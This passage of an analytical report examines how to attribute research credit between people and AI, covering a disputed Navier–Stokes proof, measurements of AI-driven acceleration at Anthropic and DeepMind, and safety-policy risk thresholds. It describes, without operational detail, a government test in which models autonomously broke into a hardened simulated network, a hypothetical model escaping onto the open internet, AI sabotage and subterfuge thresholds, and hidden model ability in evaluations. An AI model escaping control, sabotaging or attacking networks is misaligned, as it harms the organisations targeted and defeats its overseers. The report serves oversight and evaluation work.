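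By this account, staff chose the problems, split up the versions, added a stepping stone and decided which intermediate results the agents should share. Buckmaster's account is similar, but he says these details emerged only gradually. In calls on 6 September, OpenAI staff first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, and Alpöge heard that there had been "very little human input". As the conversation went on, Buckmaster learned that a whole team was involved, that it had begun with easier problems, and that Codex had helped write the prompt he had seen. If the first description had become the official one, readers would have badly underestimated how much people contributed.

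The two sides dispute whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's work influenced OpenAI's. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used a force. "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it," he wrote of this approach, in a statement quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and says he got no answer when he pressed OpenAI on whether its model had trained on those sessions. But he also says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

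OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it became public. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that its Euler result, unlike theirs, does not include an external force.

The use of a force is weak evidence of a leak. Versions C and D allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave these versions to some of its agents. Being free to choose a force also makes C easier to settle than if the force had to be zero, since a blowup with zero force would settle it too. The approach was already in published papers, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. According to the European Mathematical Society (2026), OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI's paper cites their work. This makes it more plausible that both teams drew on the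 same public source, and means that neither came up with the basic strategy.

OpenAI qualifies its denial by saying it cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Live Science reports that the company has also said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Both statements can be true, in which case the model could have learned something from the earlier drafts, but not from the breakthrough of 15 August.

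The rumour may have mattered more than any leaked mathematics. Hearing that someone has solved a problem doesn't provide a method, but it is a good reason to think the problem is within reach. OpenAI says the rumours, together with a jump in its model's ability, inspired the effort. To that extent, Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work helped to frame OpenAI's project even if nobody at OpenAI saw it. That is a much smaller contribution than supplying an idea for the proof and would not normally earn authorship, but it helps explain why the company put 10,000 agents on this problem that week.

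### The records that would settle each case

The finished results don't show where the ideas came from, though other records could. A computer-checked proof shows only that the theorem is true, and a laboratory test shows only that the repeats are active.

| Record | What it would show about the enzyme system | What it would show about the Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether scientists named reverse transcriptases or repeats | Whether staff suggested designing the flow before the force |
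| Agent logs | How the agents reached the 20 candidates, and who picked ART | Which papers the agents read, and when the main idea appeared |
| Training data | Whether it included anything from Mestre's drafts | Whether it included anything from the Codex sessions |
| Staff messages | What the scientists knew about related research | What the rumours said, and who repeated them |
| The other side's dated files | How closely the earlier finding matches | How closely the earlier proofs match |

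For the enzyme system, the public has Anthropic's announcement, an October preprint and the short extract from an agent's notes. The full prompt and logs do not seem to be public, and neither is Mestre's work, so, as Recul points out, outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI has published the proof, its computer-checkable version and a description of the effort. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts, but that wouldn't let anyone else check them. Buckmaster and Alpöge's own results on the Euler equations are public. OpenAI has not released the messages among its staff, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has opened its training data to outside inspection.

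An interaction card, like the one for the eigenweights paper, would supply the main prompts in both cases, but it would not cover training data or rumours. Outside auditors could search the training data for Mestre's or Buckmaster's text without publishing the data. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence than finding a match, because a model can also learn from summaries or from ratings of its replies.

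Reruns could answer some of the remaining questions. Anthropic could give the agents the same database with a vaguer prompt and see how often they find ART again. If they found it in eight runs out of ten, the original wording would hardly matter, but if they never did, the wording probably supplied something essential. Reruns would not test for a leak, because a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts could still draw on them under a different prompt. For that, Anthropic would need a model of similar ability whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his work, since an older, weaker model might fail simply because it was less capable.

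For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could measure the contributions of the Euler solution, the shared ideas that Codex collected, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers by rerunning the agents without each one. Repeating the effort many times would be expensive, since the original generated about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. OpenAI also replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through, so an exact rerun would need both versions and a copy of the internet from before September. Even then, no rerun could show whether OpenAI would have made the attempt without the rumours, because that depended on its staff. The best evidence would be any plans they wrote before 1 September.

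## Laboratories' measurements of AI's part in AI research

Unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, which was a single event, research at an AI laboratory continues all year, and the laboratory keeps records of its code, staff and models' test scores. It can use these records to see whether the pace of its work changes as AI does more of it. Evidence of this kind from Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared in late 2026, and the results at first seem to disagree.

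The share of code AI writes is the easiest thing to measure, but it shows little about who directs the research. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model forgets facts late in its training, and asks an AI system to write 2,000 lines of code to test the idea. The AI wrote all the code, but the researcher chose the question. If the AI had spotted the problem and proposed the test, and the researcher had run it by changing two numbers in a settings file, the AI's share of the code would be zero.

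A jump in total code is more informative. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. If a laboratory's code output rises by much more than that, either the other work has sped up too or each project now uses more code. Kwa, who works at METR, used similar reasoning to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. More code per project is a plausible explanation, since weaker ideas become worth trying when code is easier to write. One commenter on the post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

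Laboratories can also ask staff how much faster they work with AI, track the capability of successive models, count the code changes that still need a person to steer them, or rate AI's autonomy on each research task.

### What staff report

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Such a figure depends heavily on which work people have in mind. If a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week planning and 20 coding, and AI makes only the coding 12 times faster, the same work now takes 21.7 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the researcher responds by planning for 10 hours and coding for 30, that week's work would have taken 10 + 360 = 370 hours without AI, a speed-up of 9.3 times. The larger figure includes the time needed to write a great deal of code that was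 not worth writing before AI.

METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

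Measuring the trend in model capability doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its records while preparing to go public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

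The published estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that one can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect a change of pace, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and calculate

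R = (slope of the later line) / (slope of the earlier line).

For the change in October 2025, METR estimated R at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

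A single jump in progress can raise a ratio of slopes even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 10, progress doubles that year, though the pace is the same before and after the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who test only public models would have had weaker evidence of acceleration.

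Like METR's time horizons, the index covers tasks that someone has already specified. It therefore measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving at solving problems, and they may be improving faster or slower at choosing which problems to work on.

### From a faster trend to its cause

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the guess implies that without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025.

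Even if compute is ruled out, a laboratory may be improving its training methods faster because it hired more researchers, its researchers had better ideas, it copied published methods, or AI helped. All of these can produce the same curve. METR had headcount figures and interviews to help separate them, but the public has little of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz adds that they include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

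Releasing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% estimate is best read as the judgement of informed people who saw unusually good data. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but outsiders can't check it.

The percentage also depends on what one holds fixed, as does any division of joint credit. Suppose AI multiplies the rate of progress by 1.7 and other changes multiply it by 1.2, for a total of 2.04. Removing AI would eliminate 81% of the acceleration, but if AI had arrived before the other changes, it would have produced 67% of it. METR's 80% could be compatible with either figure.

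Even a precise percentage for AI's share of AI research would combine solving problems with formulating them. An AI system that only carried out people's ideas faster could produce the same trend as one that also proposed half the ideas.

Cotra's attempt to work out how much faster the researchers must be offers a clue about this. Capability grows through training compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, since not all the acceleration comes from AI. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally in the formula

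rate of discovery ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½,

then tripling the rate without extra compute requires nine times as much labour. This gives a range of 4 to 9 times, which Cotra raises to about 10 because new methods become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Cotra observes that 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. The agreement is weak confirmation because the result depends so much on the exponent on labour. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.7 implies a speed-up of about 4, and an exponent of 0.3 implies about 21.

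Cotra compares a true tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, including time to think. Suppose formulation used to take a quarter of researchers' time. If people still did all of it at their old speed, they could finish the same kind of project at most four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would therefore mean that AI had sped up formulation as well, that formulation had taken less than a tenth of researchers' time, or that they were now thinking less about each project and relying more on trial and error. The trend cannot show which of these happened.

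### Google DeepMind's view of its own research

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own research, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on that model. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

Laboratories can measure how involved people remain by counting the code changes that a person steered or contributed to. This count comes closer to measuring human direction than the share of code written by AI does, because AI can write nearly every line of a change that a person steered. But steering ranges from designing an experiment to telling an agent that it has opened the wrong file. A change that introduces a new training method also counts the same as one that fixes a typo.

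The count also depends on how agents package their work. If a person plans a project and an agent delivers it as one large change, the rate of human steering is 100%. If the agent instead delivers ten smaller changes and the person comments only on the first, a simple count gives 10%, although the person contributed just as much. A person who glances at every change and writes "use the other test" would keep the rate high while contributing little.

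DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs by itself. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging among the ways AI now helps.

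This need not contradict the October report, because AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than before. Suppose improvements had become harder to find, so that progress would have slowed to 70% of its earlier rate, and AI's help brought it back to 100%. AI would then account for 30% of current progress, while the trend line stayed straight. Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to faster releases, and Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. But those versions offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their quick release doesn't show that the best model improved quickly.

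The two statements still differ in emphasis. The October finding concerns the pace of the whole research process, so it is better evidence about acceleration than a general remark in an interview.

### Pretraining loss

A laboratory can also follow the pretraining loss of its base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but have not yet had further training as assistants. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

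L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Lower is better, provided the models have not seen the text before.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its loss is falling seven times as fast as in earlier years. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A common form gives the loss as L = E + kC^(−α), where C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last.

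Under this formula, extra compute could explain a sevenfold faster fall only if the logarithm of compute grew at least seven times as fast as before. If compute for these models had previously quadrupled every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 4⁷, or more than 16,000, a year, which is not believable. But if it had previously grown by only 50% a year, growth by a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17, a year would be enough. Analysts therefore need to know how much compute went into each model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

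The choice of text adds another uncertainty. A laboratory that trains its models on more code will lower their loss on code, even if they improve less at other things. If the test includes recent code that the laboratory's own models wrote, later models may predict it better because it resembles their own output. Scoring every model on code that people wrote before any of the models existed would remove the second problem.

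None of this would show who had the ideas behind any better methods, because the loss would fall just as fast if people had devised them and AI had only run the experiments.

### Ratings of each research task

A Chinese team built the open model *ZGCM-1* with AI agents working under each researcher's direction, and released it with a technical report in September 2026. Nine core contributors then rated the AI's autonomy on each task. The ratings, which help show where the ideas came from, were high for running experiments and deployment but low for designing architectures and learning algorithms.

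One of the team's experiments shows why these ratings might differ. To choose how the model should attend to earlier text, the team compared six designs, each trained on 10 billion tokens. A design with five local layers for every global layer processed text fastest and had the same loss as full attention, 1.93. A three-to-one design was slightly slower but had a loss of 1.92. Agents can run this kind of comparison with little help once somebody has listed the designs. Choosing the designs is part of framing the experiment, and preferring a little more speed to a slightly lower loss is a decision about how to judge success.

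The report also breaks down the team's gain in training efficiency, relative to a comparable earlier approach, into four factors:

1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2.

Training became four times as efficient through changes to the attention design, lower-precision arithmetic, an optimiser called Muon and the placement of a normalisation step. At least the first three build on methods that other groups had published, and the model Gemma 3 had already used the attention design's five-to-one mixture. Muon contributes the most, about 41% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A reader looking at a graph of the team's progress might credit the gain to its staff or its agents, though much of the invention happened elsewhere.

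The ratings are weaker evidence than this breakdown. Nine people rated their own workflow, on a model much smaller than those the leading laboratories build. They may have remembered the AI's work selectively, and the report presents its "AI-native" workflow as one of the project's main achievements. Still, a team that wanted only to advertise its agents would be unlikely to rate them low on the most prestigious tasks, and the pattern resembles the shadow evaluations' findings.

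### Biases in opposite directions

None of the measures has a bias that always runs one way.

| Measure | Overstates AI's part when | Understates AI's part when |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | AI writes long code for simple requests | AI proposes an experiment that needs little code |
| Changes needing a person | Agents split one steered project into many small changes | A passing comment counts as steering |
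| Staff estimates | People count extra work of little value | People forget help they have come to expect |
| Capability trend | Human ideas, staff or compute improve at the same time | AI makes up for a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred |
| Task ratings | A team wants to promote its AI workflow | People give AI less credit than a colleague for the same work |

A laboratory also chooses which figures to publish and how to describe them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested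 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fit a speed-up of 1.2.

A laboratory could keep a better record by noting, for each change that improved a new model, who proposed it, who designed the test, who ran the test and how much the change helped. Weighting each change by its benefit would stop a hundred minor fixes from outweighing one new training method. The record would show who did each step, though not what people would have found without AI.

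A laboratory could estimate AI's contribution to its research by randomly assigning projects to three conditions. In the first, researchers use the current model freely. In the second, the model may write code and run experiments but may not suggest what to try. In the third, researchers have only a model from a year earlier. Comparing the first two would estimate what the model's suggestions add, and comparing the first and third would estimate what a year of model improvement adds. Ideas would still pass between teams, which would make the differences look smaller than they are. A laboratory racing its competitors also may not want to slow down any of its projects.

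## What risk thresholds need to know

Developers use measurements like these to decide how cautious to be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set risk thresholds in a published safety policy. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a High level of capability only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. A model that reaches a Critical level also requires safeguards during development. If OpenAI misjudges how much of a task a model did by itself, it may take the wrong precautions.

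Most thresholds concern AI that helps a malicious person, acts without human direction, or speeds up AI research. The table gives examples from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from OpenAI's policy as OODA Loop describes it. Anthropic (2026) still listed Version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| Kind | Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Help to a malicious person | Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
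| Help to a malicious person | Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | The model can replace scarce experts for a well-funded team |
| Action without human direction | Anthropic, misaligned systems | People rely heavily on the system, and it has wide access and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" |
| Action without human direction | OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | The model can independently develop attacks on many hardened systems, or plan and carry out a whole attack from a high-level goal |
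| Faster AI research | Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers misuse, misalignment and machine-learning research. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version merged the last two into one domain. The merger is practical because a system that does much of a laboratory's research also has many chances to act against the laboratory's wishes. But the two risks need different evidence about who formulates the problem.

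### Help to a malicious person

Misuse thresholds depend on counterfactual contribution, meaning what someone could do with the model that they could not do without it. For new weapons, Anthropic specifies the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Who formulates the problem affects where the danger lies and how to test for it, although it is not part of the definition.

A novice with a harmful aim has already framed the problem but may not know which steps to take, in what order, or how to tell whether each one has worked. A model that provides this plan decomposes the problem and chooses the success tests, which may help the novice more than answers to separate technical questions would. An expert may instead have a good plan but too little time or skill to carry out every part, so a model that plans badly can still be dangerous in the expert's hands. In the espionage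 campaign that Anthropic detected, for instance, people chose the targets and built the software that ran Claude.

A trial that gives everyone a plan can badly underestimate how much a model helps novices. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a long practical project alone, 20% can do so with a written plan, and 30% can do so with a model that both plans and answers questions. The model's uplift is 25 percentage points, but if the experimenters give everyone a plan as good as the model's, they will measure only 10. Most of the biology trials described earlier gave novices either finished questions or a project already divided into tasks, so they provide little evidence about how much a model helps with planning.

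For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team can already do most routine work. It probably needs the specialist partly for judgement about which approach to try and what evidence would show that it works. Exam questions would test whether a model has the specialist's knowledge but not this judgement, because whoever wrote the questions would already have exercised it.

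### Action without human direction

Who formulates the problem matters most directly for autonomy thresholds, which concern what a model can do alone. A person who picks the next step or restarts a failed attempt with a better idea is doing part of that work for the model. To meet the threshold, the model has to break the task into steps itself, and for some risks it also has to define the problem.

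OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity lets a person supply a high-level goal, so a model can meet it by working out how to break into a network that the person chose. Anthropic's misalignment threshold also covers systems that could carry out sabotage if someone directed them towards it, deliberately or inadvertently. A test in which people set the goal measures only the model's ability to pursue it. Whether the model would adopt such a goal by itself depends on its propensities, which Anthropic assesses separately in its risk reports.

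An incident in the summer of 2026 shows that independence is only part of what such a threshold measures. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that an OpenAI model should count as Critical if it could exploit an unknown flaw, escape onto the open internet and attack another company. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe class of flaw. A complete log of what people told the model would not settle this disagreement, which is about how hard the task has to be.

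### The UK network test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much more controlled test of independence on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

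| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Whether a network has a planted route affects how much of the work can be attributed to the model. A designer who builds in a weak path has already worked out one sequence of steps that will succeed, and the model only has to find it. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to find a sequence that nobody had prepared. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. So people supplied the target, the goal and the test of success, while the models broke the problem into steps and solved it.

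According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), people also gave the model a head start by accident, through a setup error that left it with extra access. The extra access might mean the model was less independent, because gaining it could otherwise have been part of the task. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Those two conditions limit what the result means for real companies, but they do not make the models less independent.

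Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, with 95% confidence. If the error affected every run, repeating the test a hundred times would make this figure more precise but would not show how much the error contributed. Correcting the error and running the same models again would show that. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access was not enough to make the test easy. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

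Whether the extra access was a flaw in the test also depends on the threshold. It was a flaw if the threshold concerns whether a model can get into a hardened network given only a goal, but it may be realistic if the threshold concerns what a criminal could do with the model, since criminals sometimes start with access to a network.

### Hidden help and hidden ability

The setup error is an example of unrecorded human help, which makes a model look more autonomous than it is. A poor human formulation has the opposite effect. A capable model will fail if the instructions are ambiguous, the harness loses track of earlier results, or the scoring rejects valid answers. Its developer may then conclude that the model is safe.

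Anthropic (2026) describes its own mistake of this kind. In 2024, the company disclosed that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low, but omitting such techniques can have a large effect. As with the First Proof entries, choosing among several attempts can greatly raise the success rate, and a malicious user can also choose this way if success is easy to recognise.

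Earlier examples suggest that hidden ability is common. Correcting the SciCode benchmark raised models' scores by 53 to 70 points, and Aletheia solved all three eigenweight requests that Gemini Deep Think had failed, although the two used the same underlying model. Testers can look for hidden ability by giving a model several harnesses and several formulations of the same task, written by people with different expertise. They can look for hidden help by recording everything the model receives, then removing one item at a time. Testers need both checks because a vague instruction may hold a model back while a leftover password helps it in the same test, and they cannot detect either problem from the final score.

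How much certainty a developer needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of taking precautions unnecessarily. Precautions are worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Such a low threshold is a reason to act before anyone has fully worked out who contributed what. Before it designated any model as Critical, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which is a much lower standard than proving them. Attribution still matters, because evidence about hidden help or ability can move p above or below the threshold.

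### The pace of AI research

Anthropic gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research, and they treat problem formulation differently. One requires that its models be able to replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Research scientists choose questions and design experiments, so a model that could only solve well-specified tasks would not meet this requirement, however well it solved them.

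The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities improve at double the previous rate. It compares this rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, it must seem likely that continuing the trend would lead to greater acceleration.

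Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If training compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress.

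Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024 (Kwa, 2026). If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Even if that is right, it does not show that AI models are improving twice as fast.

Who formulates the research doesn't matter for the first part of the definition, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities whether people or AI systems choose the experiments. It can matter a great deal for the third part, which is a forecast.

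Two laboratories could have identical records of past progress but gain very different amounts from faster AI. In this example, both complete research projects twice as fast as they did before they used AI. In the first, formulation used to take a quarter of the time, and people still do all of it at their old speed, while AI has made the remaining work three times as fast. A project takes 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5 of its original time. In the second, AI has doubled the speed of everything. If AI becomes ten times faster at whatever it already does, the first laboratory needs 0.25 + 0.75/30 = 0.275 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6, and can never exceed 4. The second becomes 20 times as fast as it was before AI.

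Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. The first measure would be much more useful for forecasting if laboratories reported AI's share of choosing experiments separately from its share of running them.

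Anthropic changed this threshold in July 2026 to address the case where AI greatly speeds up research but progress would otherwise have slowed, so the total rate stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count as dramatic acceleration, because the two effects might continue to offset each other. AI could therefore take over a large share of problem formulation at a laboratory without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress stayed the same and the models could not yet replace all the researchers. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

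### Anthropic's decision

For most of the year, Anthropic had been finding it harder to say that it was below the threshold. In February, using an earlier version of the policy, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and subjective. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

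METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR therefore objected mainly to how close the judgement was and how little of this the public could see.

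In filings for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, added on 2 November that this had happened before, and announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day before the announcement, stated that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the expected course of the company's research.

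A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them. If the delay is six months and progress has doubled in speed, a company that waits for the scores will make as much progress before it acts as it used to make in a year.

But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to test than a measurement. Zinner points out that the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. The public therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic expects AI to do more of the problem formulation or only to carry out people's experiments faster.

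On 6 November, after reading METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, Cotra concluded without needing the forecast that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's definition allows either basis, but the difference may affect whether an outside review is required. The policy requires one when a risk report omits important information and covers "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the automated-research threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet if the company as a whole has met the threshold but its newest released model has not. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

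### When one person can pose thousands of problems

This attribution may not matter at all. If one person can give an AI system thousands of problems in an afternoon, formulating them takes almost no human effort per result, and a safety policy should simply count the results. This is no longer hypothetical, since most of the results in OpenAI's mathematics collection came from a single prompt each.

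For cyberattacks, the objection is largely right. Whether an attempt has succeeded is usually obvious, and a model that can work out the route itself needs only a list of targets. At the median cost in the UK test, a thousand attempts would come to about $168,000. The person who wrote the list would have framed every attack, but that would do little to limit the damage, because the model could do the rest.

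Research is different when someone has to decide which results are worth having. In Google DeepMind's test on Erdős problems, Aletheia returned an answer that had passed its own check for about 30% of the problems. Of the answers that mathematicians could mark, 6.5% were correct solutions to the intended problem. Suppose a mathematician poses 1,000 such problems a week and has time to check 20 answers. The system would return about 300, and the 20 checked would include 1.3 good ones on average. Posing 2,000 problems would not raise that number, but stating the problems more clearly, so that 13% of the answers were good, would double it.

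AI researchers check ideas partly by running experiments, which need computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 4% are good, and can properly test only 50. If it chooses at random, it will find two good ideas on average. A researcher or a model that picks good ideas twice as often will find four on average. Choosing well matters more when ideas are easy to generate, because there are more poor ones to avoid.

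People may not keep this role for long. In the study of research proposals, experts agreed on which ideas were best only slightly more often than chance, so an AI system would not need to be very good at choosing ideas to match them. Computers can also check some results without people, including formal proofs and many improvements in training efficiency. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, although the company redacted the analysis behind this finding. So although selection and checking may limit the rate of research, relying on them as a safeguard would be unwise.

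A laboratory could find out what limits its research by measuring waiting times in its own records. If finished AI work sits for days until a researcher chooses or checks it, people are the bottleneck, and faster models will add little until that changes. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, the limit is computing power. If neither queue is growing and AI systems increasingly choose the next experiment, the laboratory should expect its research to speed up further and prepare before benchmark scores confirm it.
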